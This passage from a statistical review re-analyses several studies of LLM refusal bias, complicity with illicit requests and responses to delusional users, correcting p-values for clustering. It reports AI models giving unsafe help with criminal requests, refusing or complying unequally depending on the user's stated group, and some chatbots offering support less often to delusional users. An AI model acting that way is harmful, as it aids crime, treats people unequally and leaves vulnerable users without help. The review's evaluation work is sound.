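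In Al Hasan and Biswas's table, mental disability has the highest rate of harmful compliance by a clear margin in only one model, Airavata 7B, at 9.0%. In DeepSeek-R1 7B, it has the lowest rate of the 13 groups. These results contradict their conclusion that models across all ecosystems protect people with disabilities less well.

### The same template for every group

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Adel Khorramrouz and Sharon Levy avoid most of the severity problem by turning 800 harmful requests into templates and inserting each of 41 groups into every one, which gave 32,800 prompts. They ran each prompt once on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and two safety settings of Gemini 1.5 Pro.

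Some patterns appeared in every model. Among religions, refusal rates were highest for requests about Jews and Muslims and lowest for requests about Taoists. Requests about Mexicans had one of the three highest refusal rates among nationalities. For sexual orientation, models complied most often with requests about heterosexuals, the reference point. In a further test on half the templates, adding a transgender identity to a rarely refused nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate.

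The study also includes a rare check of wording. Replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference.

Khorramrouz and Levy pooled each model's responses and compared the groups with a chi-square test. This test treats the responses as independent, so it counts differences between templates as noise, even though these differences cancel in a crossed design. This makes the test too conservative, so the choice of templates probably doesn't undermine the significant results.

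The study's one non-significant result is doubtful. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders, with a chi-square of 10.87 on 8 degrees of freedom. This gives the p-value of 0.209 in the study's table, not the 0.087 in its text. But if results for two groups on the same template have a correlation of 0.5, and the groups don't differ, the chi-square statistic would average about half of what it would if the results were independent. Doubling it is a rough correction. The corrected statistic would be 21.7, with a p-value of about 0.005.

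The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but it is plausible because the counts from *Dialect vs Demographics* imply a correlation of at least 0.58 between Gemma's refusals for the Black and White users. GPT-4o may therefore have a gender gap that the pooled test missed. A paired analysis of the published responses could settle this.

Khorramrouz and Levy used a matched test to compare the length of refusals between groups. They took the requests that a model refused for every group, ranked the groups by refusal length within each prompt, and found that refusals about men were longer on average.

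Most of the templates came from synthetic data, and the selection favoured short requests that made sense for any group, so the results apply only to requests of that kind.

### A pooled test with a design effect

*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used pooled chi-square tests for both crossed and nested comparisons. A language model rewrote Chinese and American court judgments as first-person scenarios. The researchers combined these with 25 criminal intents for each country, such as preparing tools or inventing an excuse afterwards, to produce 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. Ten models answered the requests, and GPT-4o gave a safe response only about 57% of the time.

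The identity comparisons used requests with added details about the user. They covered GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in the Chinese setting, and GPT-4o and o3-mini in the American setting. The sample sizes suggest that every request ran under every identity. In the American setting, GPT-4o gave safe responses to non-White users 4.6 percentage points less often than to White users, with an interval from 2.7 to 6.5. In the Chinese setting, it gave safe responses to elderly users 5.7 percentage points less often than to young adults. In each setting, both models also gave unsafe help to non-religious users more often than to religious users.

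As with the templates, pooling makes these identity tests overstate the uncertainty from the choice of requests. DeepSeek-R1's gender gap in the Chinese setting had a p-value of 0.07, but it would be about 0.01 if the correlation between the male and female versions of a request were 0.5.

The small number of identity labels is a bigger limitation. The White group has one label and the non-White group has four. For religion, the sample sizes and interval widths imply one non-religious label and five religious ones. A result for non-religious users could therefore depend on how the model responds to one label.

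The occupation results are less exposed to this because they cover 44 occupations in the Chinese setting and 48 in the American one. Models gave safe responses more often to users in prestigious occupations, but the effect is small. With GPT-4o's coefficient of 0.002 per point of prestige, a 50-point difference changes the odds of a safe response by about 10%.

Comparisons between types of offence are nested, so ignoring clusters here makes the p-values too small. In the American setting, GPT-4o gave safe responses to requests involving violent offences 7.8 percentage points more often than to those involving non-violent ones (interval 3.5 to 12.1, chi-square 11.82, 2,905 requests). But whether a request is labelled "violent" depends mostly on its type of offence, and the benchmark has about 21 requests per type.

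Wang and colleagues don't report how similar a model's responses are within a type of offence. If we assume an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is

$$1+(21.4-1)\times0.1=3.0.$$

Dividing the chi-square by this gives 3.9. The p-value rises from 0.0006 to 0.05, and the interval widens to 0.3–15.3 points. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed correlation.

| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Chi-square | p-value |
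|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0.0006 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.13 |

These figures treat every type of offence as having the same number of requests. Unequal numbers would increase the design effect further.

Even a larger chi-square can lose significance after adjusting for clustering. In the Chinese setting, GPT-4o helped more often with requests for a false excuse than with requests for help in committing the offence, with a chi-square of 36.1. But each intent has a single label, and the 2,842 requests come from only 25 intents, or about 114 requests per intent. The same assumed correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 12.3, which reduces the chi-square to 2.9 and raises the p-value to 0.09.

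### Random intercepts for personas and conversations

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) models the clustering that a pooled test would ignore. It compares kinds of conversation rather than demographic groups, but its data have the same structure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 personas based on features of 40 reported cases in which chatbots had reinforced delusions. Each persona had two versions, one with a delusional belief and one with distress alone. Another language model played the personas in 16-turn conversations with six chatbots, in which the user became more distressed and finally mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming others.

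One outcome was whether the chatbot directed the user to professional or other support on a given turn. The analysis was a logistic mixed model:

```
outcome ~ distress_phase * context + trajectory + model
          + (1 | persona) + (1 | conv)
```

Here `context` is whether the delusion was present, and `trajectory` is how quickly the distress grew. The conversation intercept is clearly needed, because turns in the same conversation aren't independent. In conversations without a delusion, OLMo-3-7B suggested support on 37% of the last four turns. If those turns were independent, about 84% of conversations would have at least one suggestion, but only 66% did.

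OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B suggested support less often when the user was delusional. The rate fell to 22% for OLMo-3-7B and from 37% to 11% for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B suggested support more often when the user was delusional.

The regression estimates one framing effect for all six models, so it averages over these opposite results. At mild distress, the delusion multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.62. In the final phase, the odds ratio was $1.62\times0.39=0.63$, which doesn't describe the better models because their effect is in the opposite direction. An interaction between `context` and `model` would have given each model its own estimate.

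The formula also lacks a random slope for `context` within each persona. Every persona appears with and without the delusion, so the data could support one. The effect probably varies between personas, since the results were worst for spiritual and messianic delusions. Without the slope, the standard error of the framing effect is likely too small. Aquilina and colleagues also compared matched conversations directly and reached the same conclusions. The missing slope is unlikely to change the direction of the result for the models with the largest drops.

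### The six designs side by side

The conclusions below apply to the models tested and to the wordings or labels used.

| Study | What carries the group label | What was sampled | What was modelled | What can be concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dialect vs Demographics* | One biography or instruction per condition | 2,219 sentence openings, each used in every condition | Logistic model with a prompt intercept | Gemma 3 12B completed fewer sentences for a user described as "Black Male" than for one described as "White Male" |
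| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | A persona named in the question | 12,701 texts, with random combinations of persona and template | Logistic model without a text term or interactions | Persona effects are large in some models and absent in others |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | The whole prompt | About 251,000 ToxiGen statements, each about one group | Separate rates for benign and toxic prompts | Failure rates differ between the groups' prompts, possibly because of severity |
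| *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* | The group named in a shared template | 800 templates | Pooled chi-square tests | Changing the named group changes refusals; the lack of a gender gap in GPT-4o is uncertain |
| Wang and colleagues | The user's identity, the type of offence or the intent | 5,747 requests based on court cases | Mostly pooled chi-square tests | Some identity labels change unsafe help; the evidence on offences and intents is weaker than reported |
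| Aquilina and colleagues | The presence of a delusion in the conversation | 30 personas, each used with and without a delusion | Mixed models with persona and conversation intercepts | Delusions reduce interventions in three smaller open-weight models, but not in the other three |
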